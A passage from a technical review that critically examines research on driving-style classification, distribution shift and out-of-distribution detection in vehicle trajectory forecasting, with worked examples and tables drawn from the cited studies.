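Zheng and colleagues applied this map to three standard forecasting datasets (nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo data) and to simulated drives from *DISC* (Senthil Kumar, Thalapanane and colleagues, 2025). *DISC* put 110 people in a virtual-reality simulator and recorded 1,205 paths in twelve situations, most of them staged near-crashes.

They sorted the paths into the six classes and treated the classes as steps on a scale from "aggressive" to "timid", with "threatening" slightly more aggressive than average and "careful" slightly less. This order doesn't come from the original ratings, where participants judged each adjective separately and v_nei raised the "threatening" rating at least as much as the "aggressive" one.

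All paths in the four datasets were classified as "reckless", "threatening" or "careful", and none as "aggressive", "cautious" or "timid". The mix was similar across datasets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that either the datasets lack unusual drivers or the map does not suit the datasets. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a map that scores three adjectives almost equally can leave a class empty even when the data include such drivers.

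The similar mix of driving styles across datasets may not mean much either, because the paper does not describe whether or how the data were rescaled. Rescaling each dataset by its own percentiles would have removed most of the difference between datasets before classification. Without any rescaling, a gap of 20 metres would add 35 points to the "timid" score and outweigh everything else.

Cars with no others nearby are another problem. Zheng and colleagues set the relative speeds of these cars to zero and report that they are then classed as "threatening" by default, so that class's share includes some cars that were driving alone. Under the published weights, however, "reckless" always scores higher than "threatening" when v_nei is zero and the other features are between 0 and 1, and "careful" scores highest when every feature is zero. Zheng and colleagues must therefore have used different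 features or scaling from Cheung and colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues also describe "timid" driving inconsistently. They report that no dataset contains any, but then compare the speeds and accelerations of "timid" drivers in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 with those of the more aggressive classes. They leave out "careful" because it has too few samples. A mislabelled class might explain the inconsistency. Their finding that more aggressive classes show higher speeds, accelerations and jerks is plausible, but it depends on which paths the labels refer to.

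### Clustering without ratings

Zheng and colleagues also grouped paths without using human judgments. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with each path as its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups, and they stopped when two groups remained. Four features separated the paths best: the largest acceleration or braking, the variance of acceleration, the variance of speed, and γ, a dimensionless measure meant to capture abrupt changes in motion. They called the two groups aggressive and normal.

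Zheng and colleagues did not include mean speed among the features, yet the aggressive group had significantly higher mean speeds in nuScenes, Argoverse and DISC. (They left out the Waymo data because of storage limits.) They take this difference as a sign that the four features capture driving style. But speed variance depends partly on speed itself. If a car brakes evenly to a stop from speed v, its speed variance is v²/12, which is 5.3 m²/s² from 8 m/s and 18.8 m²/s² from 15 m/s. A slow car can't have a high speed variance however roughly its driver brakes, so some difference in mean speed would appear even if style played no part.

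Zheng and colleagues' example from nuScenes shows a similar difficulty. Two cars approach junctions, and one brakes sharply between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds while the other slows smoothly. The first goes into the aggressive group, but its driver may be a careful person who has just seen a child near the kerb. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the features do not separate style from surroundings. An algorithm that stops at two groups will produce two even if driving style varies continuously, although they report that two gave good enough separation.

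Zheng and colleagues report that motion features and the mix of driving styles differ greatly between the training and validation parts of nuScenes. If so, a standard benchmark already contains a change in driving style that its users treat as negligible. Elsewhere they describe the training and test speeds as overlapping meaningfully, which could be true whether the difference is large or small.

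### Comparing two speed distributions

The Wasserstein distance and KL divergence are two common measures of how much two distributions differ. Significance tests do not show how large the difference is, because in a large dataset even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in speed needed to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence, used earlier for the yellow light, is here the sum over all speeds of new share × ln(new share / training share). Suppose 50 percent of the cars in the training data travel at 5 metres per second, 40 percent at 10 and 10 percent at 15. The table compares three other populations with the training data.

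| | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s | Mean | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 8 m/s | | |
| Faster | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 11 m/s | 3 m/s | 0.37 nats |
| More varied | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 8 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.11 nats |
| Some at a new speed | 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 13 m/s | 5 m/s | infinite |

Turning the training distribution into that of the faster population requires moving 30 percent of the cars from 5 to 15 metres per second, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.3 × 10 = 3 metres per second. The KL divergence is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.37. The more varied population has the same mean speed as the training data, so comparing means would miss the change, but both measures detect it.

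In the last row, the KL divergence is infinite because no training car travelled at 20 metres per second. It would also be infinite at 16 or 60, since KL divergence ignores how far apart two speeds are. In practice, its value depends on how wide the speed bins are and how one fills the empty ones. The Wasserstein distance avoids this and is easier to interpret because it is in metres per second. However, KL divergence reacts strongly to speeds that were rare in training, where a forecaster has had the least data to learn from.

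Neither distance identifies the cause. The same drivers would produce the "faster" row in a city with more wide roads. Dividing speed by the speed limit before comparing removes much of that effect. Both distances would also be zero for the two towns with the yellow light, because cars approach at the same speeds and only the drivers' decisions differ.

### Fitting a driver model to each car

A researcher can find the settings of a simulated driver that would reproduce a recorded path, instead of summarising the path itself. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), whose settings include a desired speed, a desired time headway, a minimum gap, a maximum acceleration and a comfortable level of braking. These settings are easy to interpret as driving style. The model also accounts for the vehicle ahead, so a driver stuck behind a lorry does not automatically count as cautious.

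If the fitted settings describe the driver, they should stay roughly the same from one minute to the next. Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*, tested this on NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle paths from two freeways and two city streets in the United States. They split each path in half, fitted the model to each half, and measured the distance between the two sets of settings. For comparison, they also measured the distance between different drivers' settings and between two fits of the same path. Two fits of the same path were about 15 apart, even though the data were identical.

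On the longest paths at all four locations, the settings fitted to the two halves of one driver's path were significantly closer to each other than the settings of different drivers were. Shorter paths showed no such consistency, and Kujanpää and colleagues think that noise in the fitting hid it. This is a problem for forecasting, where the history lasts between one and five seconds.

Even the positive result is weaker evidence for driving style than it seems. Kujanpää and colleagues treated a lane change as the start of a new path, so both halves of a path always come from the same lane, and usually from much the same traffic. In a jam, the two halves would resemble each other whoever was driving. Comparing each driver with others in the same lane at the same time would be a better test.

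The distance also combines settings in different units, with no rescaling described. Headways and accelerations are usually small numbers, so desired speed and minimum gap probably contribute most to it. Desired speed is nearly impossible to estimate in slow traffic because it enters the formula as (speed / desired speed)⁴. For a car moving at 5 metres per second, changing the desired speed from 20 to 40 alters the predicted acceleration by less than half a percent of its maximum. This may partly explain the noise of 15.

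Fitting separate settings for each driver reproduced the recorded speeds significantly better than fitting one shared set, which suggests that drivers differ in some way. But the fit was poor in both cases, and Kujanpää and colleagues warn that the positions, which come from video, contain errors.

*A Generative Car-following Model Conditioned On Driving Styles* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets the model's settings change within a single drive. The researchers fitted the model to parts of each driver's path in drone recordings of Athens, and the settings averaged out to about those for the whole path. They conclude that a driver has a stable long-term style with short-term deviations around it. Letting the settings vary at every time step cut the mean error in the gap from 0.060 to 0.010 for 200 drivers, but a model with that much freedom would fit better even if style did not fluctuate.

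Zhang and colleagues then combined the settings into an aggressiveness index, which rises with desired speed and maximum acceleration and falls with headway and minimum gap. They describe a higher desired deceleration as more aggressive, but their formula subtracts it. The index correlates moderately (0.55) with a style measure that a neural network learned from the same drivers.

### Asking drivers about themselves

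Questionnaires provide a check on these measures that does not depend on the vehicle's path. The most common is the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory (MDSI), which *The Bulgarian Version of the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory* traces to Israel in 2004. The original has 44 statements and sorts the answers into eight styles: dissociative (inattentive), anxious, risky, angry, high-velocity, distress-reduction, patient and careful. Typical statements are about worrying in bad weather or looking for a faster way through a traffic jam.

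Studies do not find all eight styles everywhere. *Measuring driving styles* (2015) found five of them among 364 people in the Netherlands and Belgium. *Effect of personality traits on driving style* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2018) shortened the questionnaire for Chinese drivers to twelve statements covering four styles, one of which combines anger and high velocity. Comparing scores across countries would therefore be difficult.

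Senthil Kumar and colleagues gave their 110 participants a 50-item version of the questionnaire before the simulated drives. About 83 percent described themselves by at least one of the two styles the questionnaire assigned to them, but this only compares two kinds of self-description. The correlations with driving were weaker. When another car suddenly cut in, the high-velocity score had a correlation of 0.41 with speed, which explains about 17 percent of the variation. The risky score had a correlation of only 0.13, and people with high anger scores tended to drive more slowly (−0.34). No style had a linear correlation with jerk above 0.01 in either direction. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, high-velocity drivers tended to be slower.

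Zheng and colleagues compared questionnaire styles with TDBM classes in the same data. Some participants who scored as patient on the questionnaire drove in ways that the map classed as "threatening", "timid" or "reckless". Zheng and colleagues suspect that the staged emergencies distorted the driving. This is reasonable, since a patient person may still brake hard for a deer. A map fitted to ordinary freeway traffic may also misclassify emergency driving.

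Self-reported driving style matches measured behavior better on real roads than in the simulator, probably because ordinary driving reveals habits better than a 30-second emergency does. *The value of self-report measures as indicators of driving behaviors* (2016) compared young drivers' answers with data from recorders in their vehicles. Drivers who scored high on risky and hostile driving took more risks on the road, and those who scored high on anxious and careful driving took fewer. In *Self-perception versus objective driving behavior*, a study of 62 people on real roads, self-report scores correlated mainly with acceleration and jerk, but did not accurately reflect details such as cutting curves.

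An autonomous vehicle can't give nearby drivers a questionnaire, so the inventory is useful mainly for testing whether a measure based on vehicle paths is related to a driver's habits. The tests so far suggest a modest connection that depends on the situation.

### Forecast errors by style

Zheng and colleagues used the TDBM classes to break down the errors of the MTR forecaster on nuScenes. They also built a version of MTR that takes driving style into account. It assigns each target vehicle a style class, then uses clustering to sort the vehicles in each class into smaller groups, because drivers in the same class still vary. The model then looks up a learned embedding (a set of numbers adjusted during training) for that group and the type of road, highway or not, and adds it to MTR's internal description of the scene. "Early fusion" supplies the embedding to the encoder, which processes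 the input, and "late fusion" supplies it to the decoder, which produces the paths.

| Measure | Class | MTR | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minFDE | Threatening | 1.629 | 1.066 | 2.798 |
| | Reckless | 4.541 | 4.090 | 4.158 |
| | Overall | 4.501 | 4.048 | 4.139 |
| Miss rate | Threatening | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| | Reckless | 0.671 | 0.559 | 0.524 |
| | Overall | 0.669 | 0.552 | 0.524 |
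| minADE | Threatening | 0.700 | 0.393 | 1.103 |
| | Reckless | 1.686 | 1.630 | 1.566 |
| | Overall | 1.673 | 1.612 | 1.559 |
| Brier-FDE | Threatening | 2.349 | 1.977 | 3.705 |
| | Reckless | 5.209 | 4.757 | 4.893 |
| | Overall | 5.170 | 4.719 | 4.877 |

MTR's final error is 1.629 metres for "threatening" drivers and 4.541 metres for "reckless" ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that forecasts get considerably worse as driving becomes more aggressive. They also say that careful driving is easier to predict despite being rarer than "threatening" driving, but their table has no row for careful driving.

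The miss rates of exactly 0.5 and 0 suggest that the "threatening" group is tiny. The overall rows are almost identical to the "reckless" rows, as they would be if "threatening" cases made up about 1.4 percent of the total. Two "threatening" cases and 143 "reckless" ones reproduce every miss rate in the table. If those counts are right, the comparison between styles depends on two vehicles. So few "threatening" cases would also be surprising given the claim that the classification leans towards "threatening".

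Even with thousands of vehicles in each group, the difference in forecast error between groups would not measure distribution shift, because "reckless" driving may be harder to predict. The comparison also risks being circular if the style label uses the whole path, including the future that the forecaster has to predict, because sudden braking in that future makes a case both "reckless" and difficult to predict.

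The gain from the embeddings is somewhat better supported, since it is measured on all the cases. Early fusion reduces overall minFDE by 10 percent, from 4.501 to 4.048 metres, and late fusion reduces it by 8 percent. Based on the inferred counts, MTR misses 97 of 145 cases, early fusion 80 and late fusion 76. The drop from 97 to 80 is about two standard errors if one treats the results as independent samples. Zheng and colleagues consider early fusion slightly better, but late fusion has the lower overall minADE and miss rate.

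It is also unclear whether style caused the improvement, because the embeddings carry information about road type and add trainable parameters. The table does not include a version with the same embeddings but randomly shuffled style labels, which would show how much of the gain remains without any information about style.

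## Experiments that withhold fast or risky driving from training

Zheng and colleagues compared forecast errors between style classes but did not withhold any class from training. To test how well a forecaster predicts a kind of driving missing from its training data, researchers use a hold-out split, dividing one dataset so that this kind of driving appears only in the test set.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes such a split with two functions. The first scores each recorded scene, for example by the target vehicle's speed. The second divides the scenes by score, usually by putting every scene above a threshold in the test set. The forecaster trains on the remaining scenes, except for a random part that the researchers set aside to measure its error on familiar driving. They then compare that error with the error on the withheld scenes.

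The training and test scenes have the same sensors, map format and history length, so these cannot explain a difference in error, as they might if the test set came from another dataset. But the withheld scenes may also be harder for any model, and separating that difficulty from the effect of the shift requires a second model trained on scenes of the withheld kind.

The split also depends on whether the score uses only the observed history or the whole path. Suppose a car stands at a red light throughout the observed history and then accelerates to 60 km/h. A score based on the history counts the car as slow, but a score based on the whole path counts it as fast, so it is withheld from training. The training data then contain standing cars but none that go on to reach 60 km/h, which creates a conditional shift as well as a covariate shift.

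### Vehicles that moved more than ten metres

Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022) made an early split of nuScenes by speed in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*. Each example had one second of history and a six-second forecast. They counted vehicles as familiar if they had moved less than 10 metres during the history, an average speed below 36 km/h. The split left 25,669 slow examples for training, and 7,270 slow and 3,267 fast ones for testing.

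The forecaster was CoverNet, with a list of 64 preset paths. The table gives the error of its most likely path. It also includes the result for a second split, which used parts of Singapore for training and Boston scenes with roundabouts for testing.

| Split | Measure | Familiar | Withheld | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | minADE, one path | 4.327 m | 7.130 m | 65% |
| | Final error | 9.474 m | 13.632 m | 44% |
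| Map | minADE, one path | 4.732 m | 6.111 m | 29% |
| | Final error | 10.590 m | 13.464 m | 27% |

The speed split raised the error more than a change of city, road layout and driving side did. However, fast vehicles travel farther in the same time. A vehicle at 5 metres per second travels 30 metres in six seconds, so a final error of 9.5 metres is 32 percent of the distance. At 13 metres per second it travels 78 metres, and an error of 13.6 metres is about 17 percent. If those speeds were typical of the two groups, a forecaster with the same percentage error for both would have shown a larger rise than CoverNet did.

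Itkina and Kochenderfer did not train a CoverNet on all speeds for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from withholding the fast vehicles. They also do not say whether any of the 64 candidate paths are long enough for those vehicles. If none are, part of the rise comes from the missing candidates. CoverNet dates from 2019, and the rise may be larger or smaller in newer forecasters.

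The calibration results are better evidence that the shift itself harmed the predictions. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives its predictions and the share that turn out right. For CoverNet, it was 0.021 on slow vehicles and 0.339 on fast ones. Difficulty alone would not produce such an increase, because a well-calibrated model gives lower probabilities when a case is hard.

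The split is a poor measure of aggressive driving. A driver who keeps to 40 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit counts as fast. A driver who has just set off from a traffic light, accelerating at 3 m/s², counts as slow because the car moves only 1.5 metres in the first second. The training set can therefore contain plenty of hard acceleration, while most of the withheld drivers may be driving normally.

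### Confidence on unfamiliar speeds

A planner could allow for poor forecasts of fast vehicles if the forecaster flagged those vehicles as unfamiliar. Itkina and Kochenderfer tested several measures of unfamiliarity using AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar case as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Fast vehicles | Unfamiliar maps | Forecasts per second |
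|---|---|---|---|
| CoverNet, highest path probability | 0.241 | 0.690 | 4.6 |
| Disagreement among five CoverNets | 0.693 | 0.552 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement among ten CoverNets | 0.913 | 0.553 | 0.46 |
| Evidential method, one description | 0.919 | 0.756 | 1.79 |
| Evidential method, three descriptions | 0.955 | 0.838 | 0.80 |

CoverNet's own confidence was worse than guessing at detecting the fast vehicles, with a score of 0.241, because it was higher for the fast vehicle in about three quarters of the pairs. One possible reason is that fast vehicles mostly go straight, which leaves fewer manoeuvres to choose between, although the distance they cover remains uncertain. Treating high confidence as the warning would raise the score to 0.759, but would make detection worse than guessing on the unfamiliar maps.

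The evidential method estimates how much training data resembles the present case. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network compresses the input into three short descriptions of four numbers each, one for the target's recent path, one for the map and one for the surrounding traffic. During training, additional networks have to reconstruct each part of the input, which keeps the three descriptions meaningful.
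2. For each candidate path, a normalizing flow (a network that learns a probability density) estimates how densely the training examples with that outcome lie around the present description.
3. The method multiplies this density by a fixed budget for the path, based on how common that outcome was in training, and adds 1. The result is the path's evidence, α.
4. It averages the three sets of evidence. A path's probability is its share of the total, and the total itself measures familiarity.

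The density must add up to 1 over all possible descriptions, so if it is high around the training data, it must be low elsewhere. Suppose there are two candidates, braking and accelerating, with scaled densities of 60 and 20. The evidence for each is its scaled density plus 1, which gives 61 and 21, a total of 82, and probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26. For an unfamiliar vehicle with scaled densities of 0.6 and 0.2, the evidence is 1.6 and 1.2, the total is 2.8, and the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43. Confidence is therefore lower for less familiar vehicles. With 64 candidates, the total evidence for a completely unfamiliar case is 64.

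The method assigned fast vehicles on average 14.5 percent as much evidence as slow ones, and its calibration error on fast vehicles was 0.053, compared with 0.339 for CoverNet. On slow vehicles it was somewhat less accurate than CoverNet, with a final error of 10.177 metres. Itkina and Kochenderfer do not report its forecast error on fast vehicles, so the method can warn of unfamiliar driving but has not been shown to forecast it more accurately.

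Splitting the data by speed has a weakness, which is that it also partly splits the data by road type. Evidence from the map was lower for fast vehicles too, and Itkina and Kochenderfer suggest that this is because speed correlates with road type. In their examples, the slow vehicle is at a junction, while the fast one is on a four-lane road that looks like a highway.

An AUROC of 0.955 is also less impressive than it looks, because "fast" is defined using only the observed path, and a rule that flags every vehicle that has moved more than 10 metres would score exactly 1. The evidential method is useful because it needs no such rule and could also respond to unfamiliar driving that nobody defined in advance. The map results partly support this.

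### Forecasting the past

De Vita and colleagues use a different signal, which measures how much a forecaster would have to change to fit the movement it has just received. They tested it on Argoverse 1 by removing from the training data every path whose maximum speed exceeded the median. Two other splits removed left turns and right turns. Their forecaster was HiVT, a transformer model that represents each road user's movement relative to the others and to the lanes.

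The forecaster cannot check its prediction of the future, but it can check a prediction of the recent past. De Vita and colleagues compute the score as follows:

1. Train HiVT on the remaining paths, then freeze its encoder, the part that turns the input into an internal description.
2. Cut the two-second history into halves of ten positions each.
3. Stretch the first half to 20 positions and the second to 30 by interpolation, to match the lengths that HiVT normally uses for history and future.
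4. Train a new decoder, using log loss, to predict the stretched second half from the encoder's description of the first.
5. For a new vehicle, make the same prediction, compute the loss, and take its gradient with respect to the numbers entering the decoder's last layer. The length of that gradient is the score.

A gradient can distinguish cases with the same loss. For a bell-shaped forecast with spread σ that misses by e, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ plus a constant, and the size of its gradient with respect to the predicted position is e/σ². An uncertain forecast with a spread of 1 metre that misses by 1 metre has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1. A confident forecast with a spread of 0.5 metres that misses by 0.77 metres has the same loss, but a gradient of about 3.1. The real score also depends on the last layer's weights, but this example suggests why it could react more strongly to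 confident errors. On the Shifts dataset, which includes new cities and weather, the gradient had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the loss alone.

For fast vehicles in Argoverse, the gradient score reached 0.792. The best of three standard detectors, which estimates the density of HiVT's internal descriptions, reached 0.708. The gradient score was lower for right turns (0.713) and left turns (0.703), so fast driving was easier to detect than either turn.

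De Vita and colleagues report only detection results for this split, not forecasting error, so the experiment does not show that HiVT forecasts fast vehicles badly after training on slow ones. They also omit the obvious comparison with a threshold on observed speed. The paper does not make clear whether the maximum speed is taken over the whole path. If it is, such a threshold would miss only vehicles that become fast after the moment of prediction.

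A more serious problem is that unfamiliar vehicles in Argoverse often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to unstable training after the removal of so many paths, and acknowledge that the Argoverse results vary considerably between runs. Another possible explanation is that fast vehicles tend to hold their speed, which makes their next second easy to predict. Either way, an AUROC of 0.792 is hard to reconcile with smaller gradients unless the score was reversed for this dataset. An engineer who does not know what kind of shift to expect could not tell whether large or small gradients indicate an unfamiliar vehicle.

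The method did better in Highway, a simple driving simulator. De Vita and colleagues trained a driving policy for each of three tasks, then trained their decoder on 10,000 recorded collision-free episodes. They tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision. For the collision episodes, they took the score one second before impact.

| Task | Gradient score | Best other detector |
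|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Junction | 0.961 | 0.679 |
| Roundabout | 0.958 | 0.911 |

The score takes three to four milliseconds to compute, which is fast enough to use on the road. But this test concerns failures of a vehicle's own driving policy, and a vehicle one second from a crash may already be moving strangely. The motion of a fast driver several seconds from any danger is much less obviously unusual.

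The equal mix of safe and collision episodes also understates the share of alarms that would be false in ordinary driving. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90 percent of dangerous moments but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. A planner that braked at every alarm would be unusable, but one that only left a little more room might still work.

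### Watching the errors instead of the inputs

The evidential and gradient methods both use only a vehicle's inputs, so neither could detect a purely conditional shift like the one at the yellow light. A monitor that compares forecasts with what happened afterwards could detect it.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, build on a standard statistical procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. A simple version is

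Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k),

where e is the latest forecast error and k is an allowance somewhat above the normal error. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a set level. With a normal error of 1 metre, an allowance of 1.5 and an alarm level of 6, ordinary driving keeps S near zero. If errors rise to 3 metres, S grows by 1.5 with each forecast and reaches the alarm level at the fourth.

Guo and Su found that forecasting errors in real traffic often switch between a low and a high mode as the driving context changes. With a fixed threshold, a difficult junction could trigger an alarm even though nothing unfamiliar had happened. Their monitor identifies the current mode and adjusts its threshold to match, which reduced detection delay and false alarms.

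Guo and Su (2026) present a later version in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. It describes the switching with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state determines how large the errors tend to be. The method has mathematical guarantees on detection delay and false alarms, and it doesn't need a detailed description of the errors to expect after a change. Guo and Su note that forecasts can look plausible and report low uncertainty while accuracy collapses, much as CoverNet stayed confident on fast vehicles.

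A monitor that tracks forecast errors reacts with a delay, because the error of a three-second forecast is known only after three seconds. A car that overtakes may be gone before the monitor has gathered enough errors. This approach therefore seems better suited to detecting a change across a whole population of drivers than to warning about a single driver. Because minFDE does not capture the change at the yellow light, the monitor would have to track the error of the most likely path or the probability assigned to what happened.

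### From slow roads to fast ones

*Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a TU Delft study, reaches the most explicit conclusion about applying models trained at low speeds to higher speeds, although it does not split the data by speed. The study used INTERACTION, a collection of drone recordings, to predict a vehicle's position three seconds ahead from one second of history. Training used 47,584 cases from 12 locations. About 30 percent of the 22,644 test cases came from new locations, where traffic was considerably faster. Some of these locations were motorway exits, a road type absent from training.

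Their forecaster gives a probability to each square of a grid around the vehicle. They trained seven copies from different random starting values and divided the uncertainty of the averaged forecast into two parts:

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the copies + average KL divergence of each copy from the average.

At a fork in the road, for example, every copy may assign a probability of 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right. The total is then 0.69 nats, all of it average entropy, because the copies give identical forecasts. If half the copies instead assign a probability of 1 to left and the other half assign a probability of 1 to right, the averaged forecast and the total are unchanged, but the total is now all disagreement. Disagreement suggests that the training data contained too few similar cases.

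At the familiar locations, speed and disagreement were only weakly correlated (0.25 in the validation data and 0.29 in the test data). At the new locations, the correlation was 0.71, and disagreement was especially high above 20 metres per second. In most high-disagreement cases, the vehicle was approaching an exit very fast, and some copies predicted that it would leave the road.

Li and colleagues conclude that purely data-driven models are unlikely to generalize from low to high speeds. They argue that drivers in slow, dense traffic are largely constrained by surrounding cars, while drivers at high speed keep more distance and decide earlier and more firmly.

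This is plausible, but their comparison does not isolate speed, because vehicles approaching an exit at high speed differ from the training data in both their speed and the choice they face. The weak correlation at familiar locations is inconclusive, because few vehicles there exceeded 10 metres per second, and a narrow range of speeds tends to weaken a correlation. A clearer test would use fast vehicles on a familiar type of road.

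The study also measures disagreement rather than error at different speeds, because the true paths for the test cases are not public. One copy had an overall miss rate on the benchmark of 1.96 percent at familiar locations and 6.86 percent at new ones. The miss rate at new locations was 10.31 percent without an added training term that discourages the model from confusing the influence of the road with that of surrounding traffic. That term does not target speed, so at least some of the misses at new locations probably had a cause other than speed.

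More recordings of fast traffic would not remove all of the uncertainty. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a car travelling at 79 km/h is 21.5 metres behind a car travelling at 47 km/h in the next lane. The copies of the model produce similar forecasts, but each forecast is still widely spread because one second of history does not show whether the driver will overtake.

### Withholding the riskiest scenes

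A split could also be based on risk, which is not interchangeable with speed. *Risk-aware Trajectory Prediction by Incorporating Spatio-temporal Traffic Interaction Analysis* (2024) gave more weight in training to nuScenes vehicles in risky places such as big junctions. Forecasts improved on average and in those places, but became worse for vehicles that exceeded 14 metres per second. The training data were also imbalanced in that 27 percent of the vehicles never moved.

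Stoler and colleagues introduced the split by risk in *SafeShift*. Their score combines a vehicle's speed, acceleration and jerk with measures of how close it comes to others, such as time headway and time to collision. The score also covers a hypothetical version of the scene in which a vehicle continues along its lane at constant speed, as if its driver were distracted. A scene therefore still counts as risky when a car avoids a crash by braking early.

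One experiment withheld the riskiest 20 percent of about 170,000 Waymo scenes from training. On these risky scenes, MTR's average error rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 metres and its final error stayed at 1.59 metres, but its collision rate rose from 0.044 to 0.100. The collision rate of the recorded paths also rose, from 0.005 to 0.017. Road users are closer together in risky scenes, so an error of the same size more often makes a predicted path overlap another road user's.

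*Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenet-Based Domain Normalization* (2023) had earlier divided Argoverse into ten groups and withheld three. When Stoler and colleagues applied this grouping, which relies largely on lane shapes, to the Waymo data, MTR's collision rate fell on the withheld scenes. The choice of which scenes to withhold can therefore determine whether the collision rate rises or falls.

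### ControlledShifts and its unshifted control

Navarro and colleagues put three splits into one benchmark suite, ControlledShifts, using about 45,000 Waymo scenes. Each split withholds about 15 percent of them:

- the riskiest scenes, with the SafeShift score recalculated from the viewpoint of the vehicle to be predicted
- unusual road layouts, found by converting each map into a network of connected points and grouping similar networks
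- scenes with the most irrelevant road users, whom the researchers then delete from the input

As a control, they also divided the scenes at random. They trained five forecasters once on each division. Four are established transformer models, and the fifth is a small "naive" model that receives only the target's own path. The table gives the average of the five forecasters' percentage changes from familiar to withheld scenes.

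| Withheld scenes | minFDE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (control) | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Riskiest | +10.9% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | +8.5% | −5.4% |
| Most irrelevant road users | +21.1% | +26.3% | −21.9% |

The control shows that splitting the data does not by itself produce a gap, but it does not measure how much of each gap comes from the shift, because none of the forecasters trained mainly on risky scenes or on the unusual layouts.

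The published errors allow a rough check of how much withholding risky scenes harms forecasts. Every division uses the same scenes, so a forecaster's error over the whole collection is approximately 0.85 times its error on familiar scenes plus 0.15 times its error on withheld ones. If the harm is large, this weighted error should be clearly higher than the error of the same forecaster trained on a random selection.

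| minFDE in metres | Familiar scenes | Riskiest scenes | Weighted average | Trained and tested on random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.76 | 3.35 | 2.85 | 2.50 |
| SceneTransformer | 3.83 | 4.14 | 3.88 | 4.33 |
| Wayformer | 2.11 | 2.36 | 2.15 | 2.33 |
| MTR | 3.19 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.32 |
| Naive | 10.96 | 11.29 | 11.01 | 10.69 |

Three of the five did better overall after training without the riskiest scenes. The same calculation for MTR in SafeShift gives a collision rate of 0.055, against 0.061 with random training. This suggests that much of the gap on risky scenes arises because those scenes are harder to forecast. However, a forecaster trained only on ordinary scenes may improve on those enough to offset a real loss on the risky ones, so these overall results don't prove it.

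Random differences between training runs are another concern. On the road-layout split, the naive model's weighted average is 8.0 metres, compared with 10.7 after random training. The model receives no map, so it is hard to see why training on fewer road layouts would improve it so much. Navarro and colleagues attribute all reported differences to the shift, but they trained each forecaster only once per split, so they cannot rule out chance.

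The road-layout split is the closest of the three to a test of fast driving. Many of the withheld scenes are long, straight corridors, and the example Navarro and colleagues give is a high-speed one. On this split, minFDE rose by 8 to 37 percent for the four larger forecasters but fell by 5 percent for the naive model. If the driving had been harder to predict, the naive model should have done worse too, so the unfamiliar maps may have misled the others. But the naive model uses no map, so it also has the most to gain from roads with few turns. The collision rate fell, and Navarro and colleagues infer that these scenes mainly require predicting how vehicles accelerate and brake.

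They also combine the results into two scores. Quality is the ratio of the naive model's error to the forecaster's error, and stability is the ratio of the forecaster's error under the random split to its error under the shifted split. For each measure, they take the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and withheld scenes, then average over five measures. Wayformer had the highest quality and the naive model the highest stability, which illustrates that a poor forecaster has little accuracy to lose under the shifted split.

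A model can have a good stability score even when its error rises under a shift. On the risk split, Wayformer's minFDE was 11.5 percent higher on withheld scenes than on familiar ones, yet its stability score was 1.03, slightly better than under random division. The familiar scenes were easier than a random selection, which offset the higher error on the withheld ones.

A risk score is also an imperfect measure of driving style. It rises with speed, hard acceleration and short headways, but also with crowded junctions and other people's mistakes. A cautious driver who brakes for a car running a red light is still in a high-risk scene. A split that tracked driving style more closely would withhold drivers who go much faster than surrounding traffic on the same kind of road.

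### Training on fast traffic and testing on slow

In their speed splits, Itkina and Kochenderfer and De Vita and colleagues train on slow vehicles and test on fast ones. The closest experiment in the other direction, from fast to slow, is *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026). It trains forecasters for lines of vehicles using highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and tests them without further training on two American freeways from NGSIM. *Learning Traffic Speed Dynamics from Visualizations* (2021) shows samples of both free-flowing and slow traffic from highD, and of heavy congestion on US-101, one of the two NGSIM freeways.

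Int-LSTM had the lowest speed error of the forecasters on highD, but its errors on the American freeways averaged 3.34 and 3.72 metres per second. The new model, whose training includes physical constraints, averaged 1.32 and 1.25. So a forecaster that is accurate on familiar data can still fail badly on slower traffic.

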